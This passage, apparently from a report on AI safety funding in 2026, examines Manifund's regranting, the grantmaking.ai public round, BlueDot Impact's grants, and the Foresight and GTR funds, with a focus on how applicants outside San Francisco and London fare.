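Manifund argues that since giving depends on rare hits, a few successes can prove the program's value. This is roughly true in venture capital, where one large profit can pay for all the losses, whether it came from skill or luck. But a donor deciding whether to fund the next round needs to know whether these regrantors are likely to find another Timaeus. They have backed about 200 projects, and Manifund picked its best example three years later, when the outcome was known. A fund that had chosen at random among the plausible proposals of 2023 might also have one impressive success. A fairer test would compare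 all of Manifund's 2023 grants with the proposals its regrantors passed over, or with the LTFF's grants from the same year.

Manifund's other successes depended on its funding to varying degrees. Neuronpedia had no earlier funding. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, was running part-time on $35,000 a year when two regrantors gave it about $38,000, and it now has five full-time staff. Apollo Research already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF when regrantors added $335,000, and Manifund admits that this success is less exciting.

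### Plans for 2026

Manifund is trying to run a larger program in 2026. With $2 million, it would give 10 to 15 regrantors about $100,000 each. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others. When it announced these plans, Manifund was still seeking donations to fund them.

Manifund now wants employees of AI companies to fund part of their own regranting budgets. Many of its best regrantors have worked at these companies, and some have become rich from their shares. Manifund also invites anyone with at least $50,000 to give away in 2026 to become a self-funded regrantor. These regrantors choose the grants, while Manifund signs the agreements, sends the money and handles the legal side of paying individuals.

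Manifund piloted the idea with Leo Gao, an AI researcher who wanted to make small grants quickly. Manifund's *Find funding fast* reports that Gao launched the program the day he sent over his plan and soon made ten grants of $10,000. He asked for unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to back, and said he was tired of academic grant-speak. A funder like this could be a good option for applicants with unusual ideas, even if they don't know the funder personally.

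But self-funding also changes who gets to be a regrantor. People who own valuable shares in Anthropic or OpenAI mostly live in or near San Francisco, and few people in Nairobi or Jakarta have $50,000 to give away. The new money also depends on the value of those companies, and self-funded regrantors would be among the first to run short if it fell sharply. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to the field's funding if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted thought the chance of this was at least 10%.

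Manifund has also published a wish list of 34 potential regrantors, each of whom would get a $50,000 budget if Manifund raises $2 million. Many, but not all, had agreed. The list includes eight former regrantors, six employees of AI companies, five people in policy and advocacy, and several founders whom Manifund funded early, including Hoogland and Long.

One category is for people who would extend Manifund's network to other fields, countries, organizations or age groups. The only person listed is Noah Birnbaum, a college student on leave to work at Constellation in Berkeley. Birnbaum may well know young people the others don't, but that doesn't extend the network to other countries. Manifund concedes that the list "could use more of this". However, donors can nominate other people, as they can at Lightcone Commons.

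Manifund has also extended the single-decider model to animal welfare. In April 2026 it launched the Falcon Fund, which Abramovitch runs. The fund has a special interest in AI, but it suits an AI safety project only if the project concerns animals, such as testing whether language models take animal suffering into account. Manifund's *Falcon Fund* describes grants of $25,000 to $150,000, with decisions in under a week. Abramovitch plans to approach promising people himself rather than rely mainly on applications. By September 29 he had given $140,000 in five grants, including $20,000 for training data meant to help AI models reason well about animal welfare. The fund was then offering another $500,000 with no deadline.

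To find people who would not otherwise apply on its main site, Manifund is considering a scouting or referral program and a database of everyone in AI safety, which a language model would search for likely applicants. Kidd had already given $4,000 in June 2026 to someone building a searchable directory of the field.

Scouts would help projects outside the hubs if some of the scouts lived there, but scouts recruited from the current network would mostly refer people its members already know. The database could reach people outside that network, because a model can read a blog post from Manila as easily as one from Berkeley. The database would still miss people who have published nothing, and the model might rank applicants by signals such as fellowships and well-known co-authors, which are easier to get in a hub.

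## The 2026 public grant round on grantmaking.ai

Brooks (2026) announced the round on June 29, 2026, in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*. A small team had $1 million to give, in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, for work on existential risks from AI, which are risks that humanity will die out or permanently lose much of its potential. Proposals were public, as on Manifund, but the team promised to review everything submitted by a fixed date, whereas Manifund's regrantors can ignore a stranger's proposal indefinitely.

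Anton Makiievskyi, an individual donor, supplied the money. Matt Brooks and Melissa Samworth built the website, Austin Chen of Manifund advised them, and Manifund paid out the grants.

The round was also meant to start filling a database. The team wants grantmaking.ai to have a public profile for every organization, researcher and project in the field, showing what they have done, how much money they need and what other people think of them. It drafts profiles from public sources, and the people concerned can take them over and add details such as how many months of funding they have left. A new donor with $500,000 could then find a dozen or so well-regarded projects without knowing anyone in Berkeley. If the profiles stay current, donors could also see whether a project has asked other funders for money.

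### The terms

Individuals could apply without a legal entity or a fiscal sponsor. People who had already applied elsewhere had little work to do, because the form had a field for text from earlier applications and Manifund let them import an existing proposal from its site with one click. Applications were mostly public, though applicants could keep some sensitive details private. According to Manifund's *grantmaking ai*, grantees had to post public updates every quarter and report any other funding they received during the round.

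All three reviewers were Manifund regrantors: Gavin Leech of Arb Research, Ryan Kidd of MATS, and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster who has donated more than $1.5 million of his own money. Anyone who had failed to interest them on Manifund would face the same people again. But this time the team guaranteed a priority review for applications submitted by July 13 and would try to review later ones while money remained.

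Only Leech described what he was looking for, which included critiques, tests of AI models, tools that extend human abilities, and weird ideas that might turn out well. Little in that description would have encouraged someone planning an introductory course in a new city. The team would consider people who wanted to change careers or explore a new idea, but would judge them on work they had already done.

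The team aimed to make every decision by July 28, 29 days after the launch. The longest planned wait was therefore equal to the Long-Term Future Fund's median response time in 2022 and early 2023.

One reader, who volunteered on AI safety projects alongside a full-time job, wrote under the announcement that $5,000 would make no difference to them. They needed enough to quit the job and wanted funders to be able to make pledges that took effect only if the total was high enough. Someone replied that it would be simpler for the reader to set the minimum at whatever would let them quit, such as $30,000 for six months, and get either that or nothing.

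### From 581 applications to 33 grants

Manifund reports that the round closed in July with these results:

| Stage | Applications | Share of all applications | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 581 | 100% | |
| Not screened out | 438 | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Endorsed by a reviewer | 91 | 15.7% | 20.8% |
| Funded | 33 | 5.7% | 36.3% |

The last percentage is based on the assumption that every funded project had an endorsement. The rates are per application rather than per person, because the team let people submit more than one application.

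The round drew many applications for a new program. In about a month, it received more than six times the monthly average of 90 that the Long-Term Future Fund received in early 2023 (Bergal 2023). It funded a far smaller share of its applications than that fund did, close to the 6.4% reported in *ACX Grants Results 2025*.

The budget limited the success rate, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that the reviewers had high standards. If they spent the full $1 million, they could make between 20 grants of $50,000 and 200 grants of $5,000, for a success rate of 3.4% to 34%. The actual rate was near the bottom of that range because they made a few fairly large grants. The mean grant was $30,303, almost exactly what the reply had suggested for six months away from a job.

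They could instead have given all 91 endorsed projects about $11,000 each. That would have suited people who needed money for computing or a conference, but been useless to somebody like the volunteer with the full-time job. Funding all 91 at the actual mean grant size would have cost about $2.76 million.

In another remark under the announcement, the same would-be applicant was told that there seemed to be more than enough funding and "not enough great applicants". Yet 58 endorsed projects received no grant. The remark could still be true if the reviewers endorsed projects they considered good rather than great. But an applicant who got an endorsement and no grant could reasonably conclude that money was short, at least in this round.

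Manifund does not explain how the 143 applications rejected at the first stage were screened, or whether people or software did it. Before the launch, the team had written that it hoped to use AI to triage applications in the future. Some of the 143 were presumably outside the round's scope, which was narrower than AI safety as a whole. They made up just under a quarter of all applications, about the same proportion as the Long-Term Future Fund rejected at its own first stage.

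Of the 438 applications that passed screening, 347 got no endorsement, and the three reviewers cannot have spent long on many of them. At 20 minutes each, reading all 438 once takes 146 hours, which is about 49 hours per reviewer if they divide the work equally, or 146 hours each if all three read everything. They had 15 days between the priority deadline and the target date for decisions, although they could start earlier, and all three had other work. Most applications therefore probably got either one reader or a very quick look from several.

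### What public comment can do for a stranger

The team hoped other people would do some of this work. Anyone could join the site to comment on and endorse applications, and the team set aside $100,000 of the $1 million for the best commenters to give away.

For an applicant without connections, the main attraction is the chance to reply to objections. Suppose a researcher in Manila proposes an experiment, and a reviewer vaguely remembers that somebody has already done it. In a private process, the reviewer may just move on to the next application, but in a public one the reviewer or a passing reader can ask about it, and the researcher can explain the difference or link to preliminary results. The next funder who looks at the project can read the exchange too.

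Comments can also bring in referees whom the reviewers would not have thought to contact. A lecturer who taught the researcher in Manila could confirm that they finish their projects, but this helps only if the reviewer trusts the lecturer. In the long term, the team expects commenters to build up a public record on the site, so that funders can check how good their earlier judgments were, but nobody has such a record in the first round.

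Some evidence suggests that public proposals attract attention. Manifund reported in 2023 that its regranting program reached the top of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, within a week of launching, and brought in seven new small donors. But Manifund had only a handful of grants to show then. Even three comments on each of 581 applications would take more than 1,700 comments, and readers who choose which applications to read will probably start with subjects and people they know.

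Giving commenters budgets was a sensible way to encourage people to read more widely. It also let people whom Manifund's staff had never met earn a budget by showing their judgment in public. Grantmakers are so scarce that finding a few more this way could be worth much more than $100,000.

It is unclear how well this part worked. Brooks's post did not explain how the team would pick the best commenters. According to Manifund, the entire $1 million went to the 33 projects, and the published mean is $1 million divided by 33. If commenters did direct $100,000, it must have gone to projects among those 33.

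### What people won't write in public

Public comments are better suited to questions about a plan than to doubts about a person, which often decide the outcome. According to *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, most projects within a fund's scope fail because of personal factors or a poor match between the person and the project. Few people will write under their own name that an applicant is unreliable, and those who do could cause a lot of damage if they are wrong.

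The team seems to have recognized this. It had originally planned to make all applications, reviews and decisions public, but by launch the site also had private comments, which funders could ask to see. Private comments let people be frank, but applicants can't read them, so the researcher in Manila couldn't respond if someone privately questioned their reliability.

Requests for anonymity at the Long-Term Future Fund suggest that publicity stops some people from applying. Someone who has not told their employer they hope to leave might hesitate to post a plan for doing so, even with a few details hidden.

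### Early comments and familiar names

A commenter under the announcement called the round "a genuinely useful experiment" but worried that reviewers would give too much weight to the first few comments or to names they recognized. The commenter suggested collecting the reviewers' initial views privately, then recording how those views changed after they read the discussion.

The organizers agreed with the concern. They replied that they had considered hiding each reviewer's private reviews and scores from the other reviewers, but decided against it for this round and might do it in the future. They did not give a reason.

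Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of liking a weak proposal. If they judge it independently, the chance that all three like it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If the second and third follow the first, the chance is 30%, and the donor sees what looks like unanimous support either way. Following the first reviewer also makes it more likely that all three will dismiss a good proposal from an unknown applicant.

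Following others can still be reasonable. When Kidd followed Hubinger in backing Timaeus, he was relying on someone who knew the lead applicant's work well. But applicants outside the hubs have fewer well-informed people to give the first opinion, so their applications are more likely to start with no comments or a hasty one.

Hiding scores would fix only part of this, because reviewers would still see the public comments and the applicant's name. Removing names would be difficult when reviewers need to judge a person's past work. The commenter's proposal that reviewers write down a score before opening the discussion is more practical and takes almost no extra time. It would also produce evidence about whether comments help. If reviewers often raised their scores for unknown applicants after reading the discussion, that would be a good reason to keep it public, but if their scores mostly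 converged, the discussion would be adding less than it seemed to.

The team can't tell from the 33 grants whether public comment helped strangers unless it knows which applications the reviewers would have funded anyway.

### After the first round

The team published a retrospective on August 14, 2026. Manifund reports that the team has "many ideas for the future" but will need time to finalize its plans. The organizers might hide the reviewers' scores, an idea they had raised under the announcement.

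As of November 1, the organizers had not announced a second round, although before the launch they had planned to give away about $1 million a month on a rolling basis if the first round went well. That would cost about $12 million a year, a faster pace than all the giving through Manifund in 2026, so they would probably need donors besides Makiievskyi.

The applications may still be useful in the meantime, because Lightcone Commons imports them from grantmaking.ai. Its first round, about 45 times as large, was still open when the team made its decisions in July, so applicants who had received an endorsement but no money could be considered there without filling in another form.

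## BlueDot Impact's rapid and seed grants

The three reviewers at grantmaking.ai had to judge hundreds of applicants, most of whom they had probably never met. BlueDot Impact started with an easier task, because its first grants went only to people on its own courses. It has since opened its grants to anyone, and in 2026 it made more grants than any other funder in Manifund's bulletin. By late November it had made 1,362 Rapid Grants, almost all of them that year, while the Long-Term Future Fund made about 820 grants in nine years.

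BlueDot grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, it ran its first AI safety course for 400 people in 2022, moved to London in 2023 and had trained more than 10,000 people by 2026. Its free online courses, which participants work through in groups, cover AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity (preventing catastrophic biological threats such as engineered pandemics).

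### From computing bills to living costs

After the set curriculum, BlueDot participants do their own project, and some could not afford the computing power they needed. In 2024 BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects* offered them £50 to £1,000. Participants paid upfront and claimed the money back. Only current participants and facilitators could apply, and BlueDot would not usually pay for their time, a laptop or expensive travel. A later version, BlueDot Impact's *rapid grants for bluedot projects*, kept these limits but referred people with bigger plans to a separate fund that gave $10,000 to $50,000.

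Manifund counts only 27 BlueDot grants from before 2026, worth a total of $12,012, or about $445 each. BlueDot Impact decided to expand the scheme after making 77 grants worth just over $50,000, mostly to participants and facilitators doing technical research. Some of the grants it thought most valuable were not for computing, so it began to fund events and community building too, and raised the maximum to $10,000. Staff might hold a quick call with applicants requesting more than $5,000.

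Opportunities for Youth's *BlueDot Impact Rapid Grants 2026* (2026), a notice on a listings site, gives a total of at least 88 grants and $91,000 by April. The first 77 grants averaged about $650, so the later ones averaged very roughly $3,700.

Growth was much faster after that. If the April count was complete, BlueDot made nearly 1,300 more Rapid Grants in about seven months, or eight every working day. It doubled the maximum to $20,000 and began to pay for applicants' time and living costs, which in April it had considered only in exceptional cases. In April it wanted projects to be underway, but by November people could ask for funding for time to explore a new idea. These changes probably explain much of the growth. BlueDot had also raised $71 million in total, so it could afford to make more grants.

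It is less clear how carefully BlueDot can check this many applicants. On November 1, Manifund found 18 people on BlueDot's staff list, including two "Talent Investors" but nobody with "grants" in their title. If two people made all the decisions, they would have about two hours per approved grant, including the time spent on rejected applications. BlueDot's totals leave out rejections, so the share of applications it approves is unknown.

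### Four grant programs

BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists three programs besides Rapid Grants, all for much larger sums. These were the figures in late November 2026:

| Program | Size | Decision | Grants | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | about 5 days | 1,362 | $4.3 million | $3,200 |
| Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | about 2 weeks | 84 | $5.3 million | $63,000 |
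| Seed Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | about 4 weeks | 19 | $1.5 million | $79,000 |
| Media Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | about 4 weeks | 11 | $803,000 | $73,000 |

Rapid Grants made up 92% of the grants but only 36% of the money. All the totals include biosecurity, and BlueDot doesn't give a separate figure for AI.

The Rapid Grant form takes about 15 minutes. According to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*, applicants need a worthwhile direction, evidence that they can make progress and a clear use for the money. The five days cover only the decision. A successful applicant then submits a claim, waits for any required checks and receives a lump sum, which transfer fees and exchange costs may reduce. BlueDot then asks for a short report within 60 days.

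Career Transition Grants are for people who want to work full-time on moving into the field, and they come with weekly progress updates and regular advice. The application form takes about 45 minutes. According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, staff may then review a sample of the applicant's work, ask an expert or contact a reference, and they interview selected applicants. Applicants must already have taken concrete steps towards the field, though good work in another field can count as evidence. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or PhD.

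For several weeks from May 2026, Coefficient Giving evaluated applications to its career program jointly with BlueDot but kept the final decision. It handed the program over to BlueDot in September. Coefficient had aimed to review proposals within six weeks, so applicants now get a faster answer, but they can apply to only one funder instead of two.

Seed Grants pay for the first 6 to 12 months of a new project or organization, so they are the closest match for someone starting a group in a new city. Companies can sometimes get them. Manifund reports that BlueDot also offers to introduce recipients to later funders, including Coefficient and Longview. These introductions could help a team outside the hubs more than the grant itself, because the team would otherwise struggle to reach either funder. BlueDot lists projects it would like someone to take on with a Seed Grant, but in November all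 ten were in biosecurity.

### How a course replaces a reference

BlueDot's courses bring in grant applicants and provide evidence about them before they apply. An applicant may have already spent weeks on a course, doing the reading, joining discussions and finishing a project. A fund with open applications often first learns about an applicant from a form.

The clearest example is the Technical AI Safety Project Sprint, a course in which participants carry out a small research project. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* offered them money in two stages. Participants could first get $50 to $100 for an initial experiment. If the results were promising, they could apply again for up to $500. Facilitators also helped participants find weaknesses in their plans.

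A participant in Lagos might ask BlueDot for $80 to run a first experiment on whether a change in training makes a language model less likely to flatter its users. If the experiment fails, BlueDot has lost $80 and the participant has learned something. If it works, the participant can attach the results to a request for $400, and a reviewer can judge the experiment without knowing anyone in Lagos. The median grant at the Long-Term Future Fund was about $25,000, so a bad guess cost far more, and the managers relied on references and past work.

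Someone who completes a successful $400 project could, in principle, use it as evidence when applying for a Rapid Grant of several thousand dollars, then use that larger project to support an application for a Career Transition Grant or a Seed Grant. BlueDot hasn't reported how many people have done this.

The method also has limits. Small experiments are easy to check, but BlueDot now also funds work that isn't, such as a meetup series or a month of reading. Staff can't draw on a course to judge people who have never taken one. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people, so staff can't know most former participants well either, although they could ask a facilitator.

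### From course participants to anyone

BlueDot relaxed its rules on who could apply in stages. In 2024 applicants had to be taking a course or helping to run one. The sprint grants also accepted past participants, and when BlueDot raised the maximum to $10,000, it invited members of its wider community as well. In April 2026 it still limited Career Transition Grants to participants, alumni, facilitators and active community members. By November none of its grants required applicants to have taken a course.

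BlueDot tells applicants for Rapid Grants that they are more likely to succeed if they are participants, alumni or facilitators of a BlueDot course, or active members of the AI safety or biosecurity community. It doesn't say how much more likely, or what share of its 1,362 grants went to people who had taken a course.

The two halves of that preference affect people far from the hubs differently. Anyone with a good internet connection can apply for a course, but it is much easier to be an active member of the AI safety community in London, which has offices to visit and events to attend, than in a city with no AI safety organizations. People can take part online too, but it's harder for a funder to notice them.

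### Is a course easier than living in a hub?

BlueDot has run courses every month since 2025. They are free and online, so people can take them without getting a visa, paying San Francisco rent or giving up a job. This gives people outside the hubs a way to become known without moving, though not an advantage, since people in the hubs can take the same courses.

However, the courses are themselves selective. In March 2025 BlueDot accepted 28% of applicants to its 12-week alignment course and 47% to its governance course. One of its staff acknowledged that it missed some good people because they wrote weak applications. That is probably a bigger problem for people who write in a second language, though BlueDot has accepted some applicants on their third or fourth attempt.

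A course also doesn't replace the informal contact with funders that a hub offers. Someone who works in the same building as a grantmaker can mention an idea over lunch and learn which funders are short of money and which are looking for projects. A former participant in another country may not get that information.

In 2026 a student in the Philippines who had taken a BlueDot course asked for $561 on Manifund. A summer school in Prague had accepted the student and covered the fee and accommodation, and another organization was paying for a trip to Geneva just before it. The $561 was for a bus to Prague, local transport, a flight to Barcelona and a change to the ticket home. Anton Makiievskyi, who paid for the grantmaking.ai round, replied with a link to Rapid Grants and said it might be an excellent fit.

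He was probably right, since BlueDot pays for travel and usually decides in five days. Few funders would spend an hour on a request this small, but without the money the student might not be able to attend the whole event and meet researchers whose papers they had only read. The student had already taken a BlueDot course, yet was still asking for the money on a site where regrantors don't have to answer.

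BlueDot's totals don't break its grants down by country. Opportunities for Youth gives some examples from the list of funded projects, and one of them, building up an AI safety community in Poland, is clearly outside the hubs. The others are an open-source tracker of AI regulation, tools for evaluating AI systems, and a project that follows how communities respond to data centers. People could do these from almost anywhere, so the descriptions don't show where the money went. BlueDot also reports funding meetups and community events in "multiple countries", without naming them.

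### Where BlueDot cannot send money

BlueDot Impact cannot send money to 23 countries:

- **Africa:** Burundi, the Central African Republic, Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Libya, the Republic of the Congo, Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Afghanistan, China, India, Iran, Iraq, Myanmar, North Korea, Syria and Yemen
- **Europe and Latin America:** Belarus, Cuba, Russia and Venezuela

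India and China alone have more than a third of the world's people. The same list applies to all four programs. It became more important when Coefficient handed over its career program and began sending those applicants to BlueDot.

BlueDot gives no reason for the list. Sanctions probably explain some of the countries on it, including North Korea and Iran, and the payment method may explain others. In 2024 BlueDot paid through PayPal or Wise, a money transfer company, and said this was why it could not pay people in sanctioned countries. But neither India nor China is under sanctions broad enough to rule out ordinary payments. India is probably on the list because of its law on foreign contributions, which also makes Lightcone's grants there nearly impossible.

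BlueDot's only advice is to get in touch before applying if it is unclear whether a restriction applies. The rule is about where the money goes, so an Indian citizen who lives in Singapore and has a bank account there may well be eligible, though this doesn't help someone who lives in Delhi.

Someone in India proposed service contracts to Lightcone, but these would not work for BlueDot's career grants. Under BlueDot's current agreement, the money is not a salary or a contract for services, and the recipient is not a contractor. BlueDot could perhaps buy computing power or a plane ticket itself, so that no money enters India, but it doesn't mention this option. A student in Delhi could therefore do well on a course, get promising results and still be unable to receive the $80 for a first experiment.

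### The move to San Francisco

BlueDot moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco while it was opening its grants to people everywhere. Most of its staff now work in those two cities. According to Manifund, BlueDot is building a campus for more than 200 people in downtown San Francisco and plans to grow from 20 staff to around 50 within a year. The advertised job of leading its Career Transition Grants was also in San Francisco, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a list of jobs and programs.

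Its programs for founders have moved as well. Incubator Week is a five-day event where participants develop an idea for a new organization and ask BlueDot to fund it. In May 2026 it was still in London. According to a notice on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, strong pitches received $5,000 immediately and up to $45,000 more after two weeks of progress, and the best teams could eventually get $200,000. By November the event was in San Francisco, again with up to $200,000 available and all expenses paid.

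Paying for flights and accommodation removes one large barrier for people outside the hubs, but some will still need a visa. Applications for the November event closed on November 11, five days before it began, so anyone who still needed an American visa almost certainly couldn't have attended.

The Deep Field Fellowship allows more time, running for eight weeks from February 1, 2027, and BlueDot Impact's *Programs* promises flights, housing and food. Participants who return home will probably have contacts that would have taken years to make online. But some may not return. BlueDot gives Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute as examples of where its alumni work, and all three have their headquarters in a hub. Moving to a hub may be best for a participant's career, but a city that was about to get its first AI safety group could lose the person who would have started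 it.

Founders who stay at home can still apply for a Seed Grant, which has the same $200,000 maximum as Incubator Week. They may soon have another option, Fulcrum, which BlueDot announced in October 2026 with Entrepreneurs First, a company that invests in new founders. It starts with a seven-day remote challenge, and BlueDot will consider grants for everyone who finishes. As of November 1, the organizers had not announced a deadline or how much money they would offer.

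## Two funders with a base in Berlin

While BlueDot was moving its headquarters from London to San Francisco, two other funders were offering AI safety grants from Berlin, outside both hubs. One is the Foresight Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit that also supports nanotechnology, neurotechnology and longevity research. It has offices for grantees, which it calls AI nodes, in San Francisco and Berlin. The other is the GTR AI Safety Fund, which opened in September 2026. It belongs to the Global Technology Risk Foundation, a Berlin charity that the technology investor Jan Beckers and his sister Lisa founded in 2023.

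Foresight strongly prefers applicants who will spend time at one of its offices, while the GTR fund has no geographic focus. In June 2026, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* listed a budget of about $3 million a year. The other Foresight entries below are from the program's latest call, and the GTR entries are from Manifund.

| | Foresight's nodes | GTR AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
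| Money | about $3 million a year | €50 million over three to seven years |
| Typical grant | $30,000–$100,000 | not published |
| Preferred location | San Francisco or Berlin | none |
| Applications | closed October 31, 2026 | open at any time |
| First answer | about three months after the deadline | within 21 days (a target) |

### What a place at a node includes

Applicants to Foresight can ask for money, free office space, computing power, or any combination of these. Foresight provides computing power as a budget or as access to its own machines, which are meant especially for projects that need to keep their data private. Foresight also pays for grantees to travel to workshops and gives them access to its advisers.

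The offices are mainly there so that people can work alongside each other. Foresight argues that their value comes from collaboration between peers and from the work done between scheduled events. This is plausible, particularly for independent researchers. Someone working alone on a $40,000 grant may spend two months on an experiment with a flaw that a person at the next desk would have noticed in an afternoon. Foresight's staff can also see who is making progress because they share the office, while other funders have to rely on references and reports.

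But office space is limited. In June, Foresight was reviewing applications each quarter, but only until the nodes reached capacity, so a good project could have missed out even if there was money left.

If the budget is still $3 million, it would cover between 30 and 100 grants a year of the typical size. Only some of these would be for AI safety as most funders understand it. The latest call has three parts:

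- computing equipment that individuals or communities own and control themselves
- cooperation between people and AI systems, and independent ways to assess and insure against AI risks
- the use of AI in biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology, including research on emulating a whole brain

Foresight Institute prioritizes projects that use AI to do most of the work, and would rather pay for computing than for a large team. It also requires grantees to release their code, data and results openly, which was only a preference in June. These terms suit a programmer building a tool better than they suit a training program, which spends most of its money on people, or security research whose results could help attackers.

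### Whom the in-person preference leaves out

Foresight Institute used to fund people wherever they lived. *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*, a notice about its AI grant program, invited applications from individuals, teams and organizations worldwide. *Guidelines and Policies* (2025), which covers the same program, describes AI grants totaling $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, with individual grants from $10,000 to over $300,000. At least three technical advisers read each application, and the institute aimed to decide within eight weeks of a quarterly deadline.

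Some of the money went to people far from the hubs. Foresight's past grantees include researchers at ETH Zurich, the University of Potsdam, Mila in Montreal and the University of New South Wales in Sydney. But most of them already had positions at well-known institutions, and the published lists don't include a university in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

By June 2026 the budget had fallen by at least a third and the top of the usual range had dropped to $100,000. By then, Foresight would accept applicants who wanted money without joining a node "only in exceptional cases", which it did not define. The latest call no longer includes that sentence. Foresight still gives strong priority to people who will take part in person, but they can do so by visiting a node for sprints (short periods of concentrated work) instead of using the office regularly.

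Suppose three people in Nairobi want $60,000 to build an open-source tool for auditing AI systems. They can apply, and their chances are better if one of them offers to spend a month in Berlin. That person needs a visa, somewhere to stay and a month away from any other job or from their children. If all three moved to Berlin, they would still be outside the hubs, and Nairobi would lose the team. BlueDot's fellowship in San Francisco creates the same problem. Moving would defeat the purpose of a local course or a series of meetups.

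The Berlin office makes the preference easier to satisfy for some people outside the hubs. EU citizens can move to Berlin without a visa, so a researcher in Warsaw or Athens can join that office far more easily than the one in San Francisco. The Berlin office makes much less difference for an applicant in Lagos or Manila.

Foresight has since added what it calls a community xNode in Cape Town, with the Cape Institute for Safe AI. The node could give researchers in South Africa colleagues and a connection to Foresight's network. But Foresight's desks for grantees are in San Francisco and Berlin, and its preference for in-person work also applies to those two cities. A researcher who works from Cape Town every day may therefore still count as remote when applying for a grant.

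Groups elsewhere can offer to start an independent node. Foresight offers teams it considers a good fit advice on computing, introductions and a small amount of seed funding, though it doesn't say how much. This would suit a group that already has members and a room, since it could build up AI safety work in its own city instead of sending people away. It's less useful to one person with a research idea.

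With an applicant's consent, Foresight may pass their application to Lightcone Commons, whose funders don't require anyone to work in an office. This gives people who cannot travel another reason to fill in Foresight's form. But Foresight shares only selected applications, so applying to Lightcone directly is safer.

### A Berlin fund with no geographic focus

Jan Beckers founded BIT Capital, a Berlin investment firm. According to Manifund, he committed the €50 million on September 14, 2026. That would be about €7.1 million a year over seven years, or €16.7 million a year over three. Even the slower pace is more than twice Foresight's budget.

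The fund supports early-stage organizations and individuals at any point in their careers. It looks for people working in broad areas instead of setting projects. These areas include loss of control over AI, cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, concentration of power, and international agreements. The fund also offers strategic and operational help.

Applicants send a proposal of one to three pages and a CV. The fund aims to respond within 21 days with either a decision or an invitation to a call, though the money may take much longer. But a quick rejection leaves an applicant time to try another funder. Someone who applied to Foresight in early September would have to wait until about the end of January for an answer.

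It is too early to know whether the fund will meet its target. It lists four staff members, including the two Beckers, and Manifund estimates that the four amount to about two full-time people. Two full-time people work roughly 320 hours a month between them. If they received 90 applications a month, as the Long-Term Future Fund did in early 2023, they would have about three and a half hours for each. If they received 581 in a month, about as many as grantmaking.ai did, they would have 33 minutes for each, and in practice less, because they also have to manage existing grants.

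It's hard to say how much the fund will matter for small projects, because it has not published grant sizes and Manifund doesn't list any grants from the new €50 million. The money could pay for about 140 to 330 grants a year at €50,000 each, but only 14 to 33 at €500,000. The fund says it will support anything from initial research or computing costs to several years of building an organization, so either size is possible.

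The foundation's earlier grants are the best evidence of its taste. Manifund names four recipients since 2023:

- Apollo Research in London, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior
- the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank on the risks of AI
- The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns
- Safe AI Germany, a national organization that trains people to work on AI safety

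At least two of the four grantees are German and one is in a hub. None is obviously from outside Europe. Four grantees are too few to show a preference, and the foundation made these grants before it invited applications from everywhere. The grants are what one would expect from a small foundation that found projects through acquaintances, and open applications may change the mix.

A funder with no geographic focus may still be unable to pay applicants in some countries, as BlueDot's list of excluded countries shows. Manifund doesn't mention a similar list for the GTR fund, so an applicant in India would do well to ask before writing a proposal.

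### What a funder's location changes

A fund's location affects who hears about it, even if the fund ignores where applicants live. Beckers announced his fund in a German press release, *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit* (2026), which appeared on a German financial news site. The site's readers probably include more potential co-funders, whom the fund is also looking for, than AI safety researchers in Nairobi. People in the field can find the fund in Manifund's bulletin, but only if they know the bulletin exists. In Germany, the foundation's grantees can also spread the word. Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) had nearly 300 registrations for its launch event and was helping to start local groups in Frankfurt, Bonn and Nuremberg.

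SAIGE's history also shows how far founders may travel to meet donors. Jessica Pu Wang started it in January 2026 with her own money and asked for donations on Manifund. When Austin Chen of Manifund gave some of his own money in February, Wang replied that she was landing in San Francisco that day and would like to thank him in person. An effective altruism conference was about to begin there. Another donor, who gave a small amount, mentioned having met her in the city. Later an organizer from AI Safety Tokyo talked to Wang at a conference in London, another hub, and then donated too.

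A Berlin funder can spare a German founder some of these flights, but it does not guarantee early money. The Beckers' foundation had been in Berlin since 2023, yet in March 2026 SAIGE still described itself as entirely self-funded. SAIGE was only about two months old then, so it had not waited long. But Wang had already found her first donors through a public website and a trip to California.

Being nearby may help a funder most in checking references. Chen had not spoken with Wang when he donated. He explained that her record seemed solid, that he knew a couple of the people involved, and that he was impressed by how many others had expressed support. The supporters on SAIGE's Manifund page included a community builder in Berlin, an organizer of a local group and an organizer of AI Safety Camp. Several of the people who praised the project were also involved in it, as an adviser, a speaker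 or a would-be mentor. That is normal for a new organization, since the people who know it best are often those who help it, but their praise is weaker evidence than an outsider's.

A grantmaker in Berlin could find someone outside the project to talk to, such as a former colleague or a local organizer who had decided not to join. They could also go to an event and see how many people came back for the second session. Both would be harder for a funder in California.

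This advantage doesn't extend far. A Berlin grantmaker probably knows no more about referees in Nairobi than one in San Francisco does. If the GTR fund relies on people it already trusts, it may help Germans the way funders in the hubs help people nearby, but applicants in Africa or Asia would gain little beyond another fund to apply to. The fund also takes nominations by email, which could help these applicants if some of the nominators live in their regions.

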